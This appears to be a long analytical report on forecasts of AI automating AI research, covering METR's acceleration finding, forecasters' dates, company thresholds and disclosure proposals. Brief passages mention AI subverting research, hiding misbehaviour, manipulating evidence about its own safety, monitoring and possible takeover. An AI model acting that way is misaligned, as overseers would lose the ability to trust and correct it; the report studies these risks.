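The filtered simulation gives the earliest date for two reasons. In its median run, AI's research taste matched a median human researcher's by September 2026, a higher level than the simple taste method usually assumes. The simulation also models how faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. The methods based on taste, labour uplift and automation levels omit this feedback, and including it would make their dates earlier.

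The simulation's dates become later when the runs must also match an AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May 2026. Rising from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is steep, but most of the runs that had to match only the November figure rose even faster.

The labour uplift method gives the latest date, but that date could be too early or too late. Lifland and colleagues think growth may be faster than the steady exponential the method assumes, and that the staff reports may be too optimistic. The toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone, which Davidson regards as unsettled.

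Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Most of the methods rely on Anthropic's records, its staff's opinions or METR's interpretation of both. If the true acceleration at Anthropic was 1.3x instead of 2x, several of the dates would be later.

### Other forecasts and what they predict

Jack Clark's best-known forecast, which predates METR's assessment, is in *Import AI 455*. He gives a chance of over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He expects someone to demonstrate this sooner on a model well behind the frontier, perhaps within a year or two, because frontier models cost far more and take many people's hard work. He says he holds this view reluctantly and bases it mainly on public information.

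OpenAI has set targets of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The automated researcher would still work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet the second target without replacing its staff.

Anthropic has predicted that "powerful AI", Amodei's term for a model that outperforms Nobel Prize winners, will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that the company deserves some credit for making a prediction, but that the prediction is unlikely to come true and should be more precise.

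The day after METR's assessment appeared, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She thinks a reasonable default assumption is that AI will speed researchers up more and more as it improves. But she also thinks this speedup has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was more cautious in spring 2026. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, a summary of one of his posts, reports that he gave "AI R&D parity" a 19% chance by the end of 2027 and a 30% chance by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031. Parity is the point where a company would lose less by firing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020.

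A 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the pace of progress instead. Eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That period would have to begin by January 2027, so the pace would have to triple almost immediately and average that for two years. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

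| Forecast | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that a company would choose over the world's best human research team | likely in 2027 |
| Greenblatt, spring 2026 | a company could better spare its human researchers than its AI | 19% by end of 2027, 30% by end of 2028 |
| Clark | AI that could plausibly build its successor alone | over 60% by end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | automated researcher under human supervision | target of March 2028 |
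| Anthropic | "powerful AI" | by early 2027 |
| Cotra | superintelligence | within a year, if acceleration compounds |
| METR's pilot | pace of progress triples for two years | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) before 2029 |

### How much of the disagreement is about words

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people use "timelines" for different events that could be years apart: the arrival of a capability, its first effect on the physical world, the moment when people no longer control the outcome, or human extinction.

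The definition of a milestone can shift its forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Different phrasings of the same question can shift answers by another ten to fifteen years.

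Differing definitions don't fully explain the differing dates, because some harder milestones have earlier dates than easier ones. Cotra's extrapolation gives superintelligence, the hardest event in the table, one of the earliest dates. Greenblatt's parity looks easier to reach than a superhuman AI researcher, because it compares AI with a company's actual staff, not with the best team in the world. Yet in spring he gave parity only a 30% chance by the end of 2028, while in August Kokotajlo gave the harder milestone 50%. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree widely.

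In response to METR's assessment, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, as the AI Futures Project defines that milestone, a little below 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6–12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

METR's pilot suggests that much of the gap between experts and superforecasters was about how good AI would get. When participants imagined AI that beats people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the experts' median forecast barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose from 8% to 18%. The groups divided again when they imagined an expert panel agreeing that AI could replace human researchers. The experts then thought a tripled pace more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more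 sceptical. They doubted that replacing the researchers would speed things up that much, which is the same dispute that economists have about bottlenecks. The pilot had only 18 participants, so these medians are fragile, and METR offers them as suggestive evidence.

### How earlier forecasts have done

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AI will replace human AI researchers, because it hasn't happened. Only intermediate predictions can be tested so far, and forecasters did badly at predicting one such result, METR's finding of November 2026.

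In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November. Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. The August update said the group's forecasts had hardly changed and that its authors felt "somewhat more confident" in them.

A result this surprising may mean that either the forecasters or the measurement was wrong. Suppose METR would have reached its conclusion 80% of the time if AI really were speeding up progress 1.7-fold, and 10% of the time if it weren't. Someone who had given the speed-up a 4% chance should then raise that to 25%. Filtering the simulation in effect raises it to 100%, because every run without the speed-up is discarded. The remaining runs are also the most extreme, so their dates may be far too early if the acceleration had a cause that the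 simulation leaves out. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had missed the acceleration but reached no strong conclusion.

However, 4% may have been a poor starting point. Mowshowitz thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, and asks whether they needed METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own pace.

The group's forecasts have also changed considerably. In the scenario AI 2027, published in April 2025, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher in August. By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder*, a milestone similar to the superhuman coder, was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median to mid-2028. By November, the whole group expected the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

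Part of the change in spring came from data. Newly tested models had longer time horizons than expected, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also changed his judgement of what an automated coder would need, lowering the required 80% time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, this second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

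The group graded its own AI 2027 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). In February it found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July it raised this to about 75%. The figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rapid acceleration that it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to the end of 2028, and the superhuman AI researcher would arrive in about May 2028 instead of August 2027. That arrival date is later than the dates from five of the six methods in the November update and close to the sixth. The calculation is crude because it stretches every part of the scenario equally. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth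 in training compute and staff to slow, which would make the dates later, and AI's effect on research to make them earlier.

The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift, the measure closest to research automation, was only 17% of what AI 2027 had predicted, and that the forecast's overall score came mostly from measures such as benchmark results and data centre construction. Revenue at the leading companies was 80% of the prediction at the time and later exceeded it.

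By November the comparison for uplift had reversed. Lifland and colleagues calculate that an AI-driven pace of 1.7 puts reality five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became useful to researchers very suddenly during 2026, or the estimates before and after METR's assessment don't measure quite the same thing, or both. The later figure comes from one company and depends on METR's guess about how much of the company's acceleration AI caused.

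Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted a score of 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and models reached 94% by September.

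This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI progress is about to slow down, but a weaker reason to believe that AI will replace human AI researchers in 2027. Neither performance on mathematics problems nor revenue measures whether AI can decide which experiments a company should run. Mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, and revenue depends on what customers will pay for.

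### The case against 2027

Karthik Tadepalli endorsed METR's findings at first but later became less comfortable with them. His objections about experiment compute and self-reported uplift weaken the case for the figure of 1.7. If he is right, the filter applied to the simulation kept the wrong runs.

He also objects to treating a superhuman AI researcher as the last milestone before superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's model treats the remaining progress as another research problem, which automated researchers solve quickly. People who expect slower progress usually disagree, because AI may need data from other fields that AI research can't supply. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its assessment gives them no reason to change their minds. Davidson also separates the two questions. After METR's assessment, he became much more confident that AI research would be automated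 early, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

Tadepalli calls people's reactions "suspiciously asymmetric". Many forecasters changed their dates within days of METR's assessment. He counts Google DeepMind's return to the leading AI developers as evidence against research automation giving a decisive advantage, but it got no comparable response.

Naam makes a more empirical argument. AI 2027 and extrapolations of METR's time horizons imply that by 2027 AI should complete tasks that take people years. Naam calculates that for real work inside OpenAI and Google, AI 2027's projection of the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time is already more than 110 times too high. Greenblatt had described a much smaller gap in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He wrote that time horizons on companies' internal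 tasks seemed only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that the gap didn't seem to be growing quickly. But he was probably discussing horizons at 50% success, which a few impossible tasks affect much less than horizons at 80%.

Naam's comparison of growth rates is harder to dismiss. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either forecast predicted. Impossible tasks can't easily explain this, because a constant share of them would lower the horizon by the same factor in both months and leave its growth unchanged. A better objection is that people give agents harder work as the agents improve. The comparison also covers only four months, and OpenAI's data are poorly suited to testing a forecast that depends mostly on Anthropic. Naam acknowledges that he uses little Anthropic data and blames the company for publishing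 so little.

OpenAI's November figures suggest that the work left to automate is spread unevenly across tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. At those rates, a company can automate a lot of work and still be far from replacing its researchers. Replacing them requires AI that can also do the tasks it now fails most often, or a way to do without those tasks.

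Sceptics who rely on such weak spots risk underestimating AI, as Greenblatt once did. He had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. By spring 2026, he thought it was about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. Companies might therefore get further than today's failure rates suggest by reorganising research into work that is easy to check, although he says that not much current AI research is like this.

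### What a deliberate slowdown would change

The November forecasts describe what happens if companies and governments don't choose to slow down. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened, no superhuman AI researcher might appear in 2027 even if the forecasts were right about what was technically possible. This will make the forecasts harder to score, and it is why Mowshowitz treats collective action as a separate reason the dates could be later.

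In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated in its December response, *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

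The small effect makes sense if most progress happens outside the big training run. Anthropic's researchers can continue their smaller-scale work and spend the six weeks finding better algorithms, so the model they start in January should be better than one started earlier. Chips reserved for pretraining may also become available for experiments. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, its researchers soon found other uses for most of the chips.

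As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This interrupts the loop of AI improving AI more directly, but only briefly. If the company finished a frontier model every three months, its researchers would lack the newest one about 15% of the time, and could still use the previous one.

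## Signs that a fleet of AI researchers has arrived

Nobody can score a forecast for 2027 without a way to tell whether the fleet exists. Counting agents isn't enough, since a company could run 100,000 that mostly repeat each other's work. Nor is a faster pace of progress, because a company can also get that by buying chips. Five conditions have to hold together:

| Condition | Measurable sign | Who has the data | Value that would count | How it could mislead |
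|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies can replace a strong human team | results when the copies choose and run the experiments, compared with a top team on the same chips | the company | as good or better on several projects | people may still pick the projects or discard the bad results |
| Many run at once | agents doing research per human researcher | the company | 30 | includes agents that are waiting or duplicating work |
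| Each works faster than people | time from assignment to a result that colleagues accept | the company, or outside testers for released models | a thirtieth of the best researcher's time | the tasks may suit AI unusually well |
| The cost is bearable | cost per accepted result, with failures and human checking included | the company | at most five times the human cost | the company decides what price to put on its own chips |
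| Progress speeds up as a result | yearly gain in capabilities, including unreleased models | the company, and evaluators it lets in | twice the best earlier sustained rate | extra chips or a slow baseline may explain it |

Both figures of thirty come from AI 2027's definition of a superhuman AI researcher. The limits for cost and pace come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Smaller values could still matter a great deal. Ten copies per researcher, each working ten times as fast as a person, would add the labour of a hundred people for every researcher on the staff.

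The conditions need not be met in the order the table lists them. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had probably about doubled its pace, although Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

Replacing a team is the hardest condition to check, because companies rarely let AI run a research programme alone. A company could test this on a small scale by setting aside 2% of its experiment chips for three months, giving half to a fleet and half to a strong human team, and comparing the compute multipliers that each finds. It would have to keep the fleet from taking ideas from code that the rest of the company writes during the test.

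### When more automation only keeps up

AI can take over more and more of the research without visibly changing the pace of progress, because ideas get harder to find and a company needs growing research effort just to maintain its pace.

Suppose software efficiency triples every year and r, the returns to software research, is 1.2. Research effort then has to grow about 2.5-fold a year to sustain that pace. If hiring and new chips supply only 1.8-fold growth, AI has to raise the total by another 39% each year. After three years, AI would be multiplying the company's research effort by 2.7, but software efficiency would still be tripling every year.

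AI would be valuable in that case, because without it progress would eventually slow to a doubling each year. But its contribution would not be visible from the pace alone, and someone who looked only at the share of work done by AI might expect an explosion. Cotra applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's faster pace, which takes an ever larger labour uplift to maintain.

A commenter on Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output reports something similar from product development. The commenter's team can now test more ideas at lower cost, but finds good ones about as often as before.

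### What researchers propose to track

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for how much of the research AI does, how fast AI progresses, and how well people oversee the work. They expect no single metric to be reliable and want companies to interpret several together.

One sign is a rising *capital share*, the part of research spending that goes to capital such as chips instead of people. A company that spends $2 billion on research staff and $4 billion on research computing has a capital share of 67%. If it uses AI researchers instead of hiring more people and its computing bill rises to $10 billion, the share becomes 83%. But the share would also reach 83% if the company spent the extra $6 billion on bigger experiments, and AI companies spent a growing fraction of their money on compute for years before agents could do much research.

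The distribution of compute, another proposed metric, helps distinguish between these explanations. If most of the extra $6 billion pays for running models that do research, the company is probably building a fleet, whereas if it pays for training runs, the company may only be running larger experiments. The number of human researchers also helps, though a company may want to hire more researchers if they have become more productive.

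Chan and colleagues also want companies to record how researchers spend their time. A shift from writing code to checking it would suggest that agents have taken over the writing. It wouldn't show how good the agents are, because checking takes longer when agents produce more code and also when they make more mistakes. Time records take somewhat more effort to collect than spending or staff numbers, and Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups build the tracking software.

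Several other metrics concern what Chan and colleagues call the *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If agents triple the number of changes that need review and people review only twice as many, the gap grows. AI could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept.

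To track this, a company could list what its agents may do without permission and count the important decisions in which it uses AI. With more effort, it could record incidents in which an AI subverts the research process. The most laborious proposal is to recheck old work for errors that reviewers missed. A rise in both high-stakes use and defects would worry Chan and colleagues more than a rise in either alone.

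They also recommend measuring safety research separately from capabilities research, because a single figure for the whole company would not show whether safety research was speeding up less. Safety research may be harder to speed up because success is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour.

Toner and colleagues, reporting on the Georgetown workshop, sort the indicators into broad measures of AI capability, benchmarks specific to AI research, and signs from inside companies. They found the existing evidence insufficient and want more systematic collection, but they doubt that better data would end the disagreement between people who expect a plateau and people who expect an explosion. The two groups make different assumptions about how research works, so they can interpret the same numbers differently.

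If the share of tasks that AI leads jumps, one person may conclude that AI is finishing the easy tasks and will then get stuck, while another may conclude that it is on its way to doing every task. Their disagreement would be easier to settle if both had predicted the next year's figures. An explosion should repeatedly increase the pace of progress, while a one-off gain should leave the pace steady or falling, even as AI's share of the work keeps rising.

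### The companies' own thresholds

The three leading American developers have each defined a level of research automation that calls for stronger precautions. Anthropic's version took effect in July 2026 and was still the latest on its policy page in early December. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries below use the wording of those companies' 2025 frameworks.

| Threshold | What it measures | Value | What crossing it triggers |
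|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | whether models could replace all its research scientists and engineers | at no more than five times the cost | security, monitoring and alignment projects, with public reports |
| Anthropic, acceleration | pace of improvement in overall capabilities | double, with automation plausibly a substantial cause | the same |
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | how much help each researcher gets | equal to a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | stronger security |
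| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | whether AI can do the research by itself, or how fast models improve | a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | pace of AI progress after AI has helped with it | "substantially" above historical rates | stronger security and a safety review, including for large-scale internal use |
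| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | whether AI could replace any Google team that improves AI algorithms | at roughly comparable cost | stronger security still, and a safety review |

A company that doubled its pace with AI would cross Anthropic's threshold, and arguably Google DeepMind's, which doesn't specify a number. It would still be well short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's "Critical" level, but reaching that level has a harsher consequence, because development has to stop. OpenAI's lower level, "High", is based on how much AI helps researchers rather than on the pace of progress, so a company could reach it even if its models improved no faster than before.

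Anthropic's definition of acceleration is the most detailed. It requires the company to "observe or expect" a doubled pace. The company compares that pace with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

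Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. An early 2026 version of the policy used the phrase "compress two years" of progress, and Anthropic clarified the definition that April after readers found it unclear.

The second comparison makes the threshold harder to reach. In the example where AI keeps software improvement at threefold a year, software progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, but it never exceeds its previous record. A company could depend on AI for much of its progress and stay below the threshold indefinitely.

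### How Anthropic crossed its own line

METR was mostly expressing uncertainty when it wrote that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

By 6 November, Cotra had concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold in its policy. Her reading fits the policy's rule on causes. The pace had roughly doubled in total, and the policy requires only that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling, so METR's guess of about 80% is more than enough.

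METR's baseline is a weaker point. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy uses the fastest sustained stretch without much AI help. If Anthropic's best three generations improved 20% faster than that average, an acceleration of 1.9 would count as only 1.6 under the policy. But AI was already helping somewhat in 2025, so the average may be higher than a baseline without AI.

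Anthropic changed its position within weeks. According to Mowshowitz, its September report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Zinner traces the later changes through Anthropic's filings for its share sale. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

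On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it had now crossed the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It said the decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before, the company had said that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the whole research staff. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the report covers a single model and the 10 November document covers where the company's research is heading.

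A company that acts on expectations can respond sooner than one that waits for a firm trend, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them. If a company needed three new models to be sure of the trend, and released one every three months, it would wait nine months. If progress had doubled in speed, those nine months would bring as much progress as a year and a half did before.

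Outsiders have little to check, however, because the filing doesn't specify the future models or the size and date of the expected acceleration, and METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts. Companies can face legal trouble for hiding risks from investors, so they may tend to overstate risks in a share filing. But Anthropic also removed an earlier statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold, which would be an odd change if the new wording were only a legal precaution.

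Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to a list of projects but does not require it to pause. Anthropic plans unusually ambitious security research and an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development. AI would search those logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the company's published principles for its models. The company also has to assess its models' alignment systematically and report what it finds.

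*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap. Anthropic says that missing those goals would "reflect poorly" on it. The company had already reached one of them by the time it crossed the threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, which it tested against the results of its public bug bounties for biological weapons filters. The target date had been January 2027.

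Outside review also becomes required when a risk report covers models past the threshold and has major redactions. At least one reviewer without a financial interest in Anthropic must get a version with only legally necessary redactions and say publicly whether the company removed too much. The reviewer still can't publish trade secrets. Readers would learn more about the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, but not necessarily the numbers behind it.

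At this level, the policy has stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It says developers should be able to show that even their chief executive, or thieves backed by a powerful state, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. They should also consider that AI systems may have manipulated the evidence about their own safety, since those systems may by then be doing much of the safety analysis. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to all of these recommendations alone.

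It does promise to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and can't otherwise make a strong case that the risk is contained. That promise is unlikely to apply soon, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind are level or close behind. Twenty days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced a delay to pretraining, which went beyond the list of projects.

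### What outsiders can see

Released models are the best public evidence, and outsiders can test them without permission, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November. But companies use new models internally first, so a fleet could exist before anyone outside has seen a model capable enough to be part of it. If a company held back its strongest models, its progress would appear to outsiders to slow down.

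Testing a released model also reveals little about the scale of its use. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. Companies may therefore routinely use skills that outside testers can't afford to discover.

Job advertisements and professional profiles reveal hiring. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups start by estimating researcher numbers and the distribution of compute from public sources. A company that stopped hiring researchers while its models kept improving faster would deserve attention, though a hiring freeze alone could just mean the company was short of money.

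Spending on chips appears in financial filings. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had $895.4 billion of compute commitments and revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. They show that the company expects to use an enormous number of chips, but the total doesn't separate chips for customers from chips for research, or chips for running experiments from chips for running AI researchers.

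Revenue is even easier to follow, but it is easy to misread. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of the total rises, even if neither company grows faster than before.

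For example, if one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed. A chart of the best AI model from any company can bend upwards in the same way when a faster-improving developer takes the lead.

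Published research will probably become a less reliable sign of such a fleet as automation advances. The fleet's most valuable discoveries would be ways to train better models, which a company has strong reasons to keep secret. METR's assessment lost most of its key evidence for that reason. A large number of papers would show that agents can write papers, but not that they had discovered anything valuable. A lack of papers could mean either that the agents had found nothing or that they had found something too useful to share.

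Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems operate outside the company. The most suspicious pattern to an outsider would be research hiring that levels off while chip spending rises and each new model arrives sooner and improves more on the last. Ordinary commercial reasons could explain any one of these changes.

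### Proposals for disclosure

When the Georgetown report came out in January 2026, information about research automation depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release. Some new laws required transparency about advanced AI, but Toner and colleagues found that these laws did not focus on research automation. The report recommends carefully designed disclosure and sets out options for policymakers.

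Anthropic proposes its automation index and its measures of oversight and compute as metrics for leading AI companies in general. It plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor the figures and report incidents. Comparisons over time would need care, because Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if companies agree to slow development.

For information too sensitive to publish, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide figures. They name compute distribution, capital share, high-stakes uses of AI and subversion incidents as good candidates. Confidential reporting would ease some of the companies' worries about helping competitors.

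Industry-wide figures would also obscure one company pulling ahead. If three companies keep their old pace and a fourth doubles its pace, the average acceleration is only a factor of 1.25. A government would need each company's figures to notice the fourth company's acceleration, even if it published only the average.
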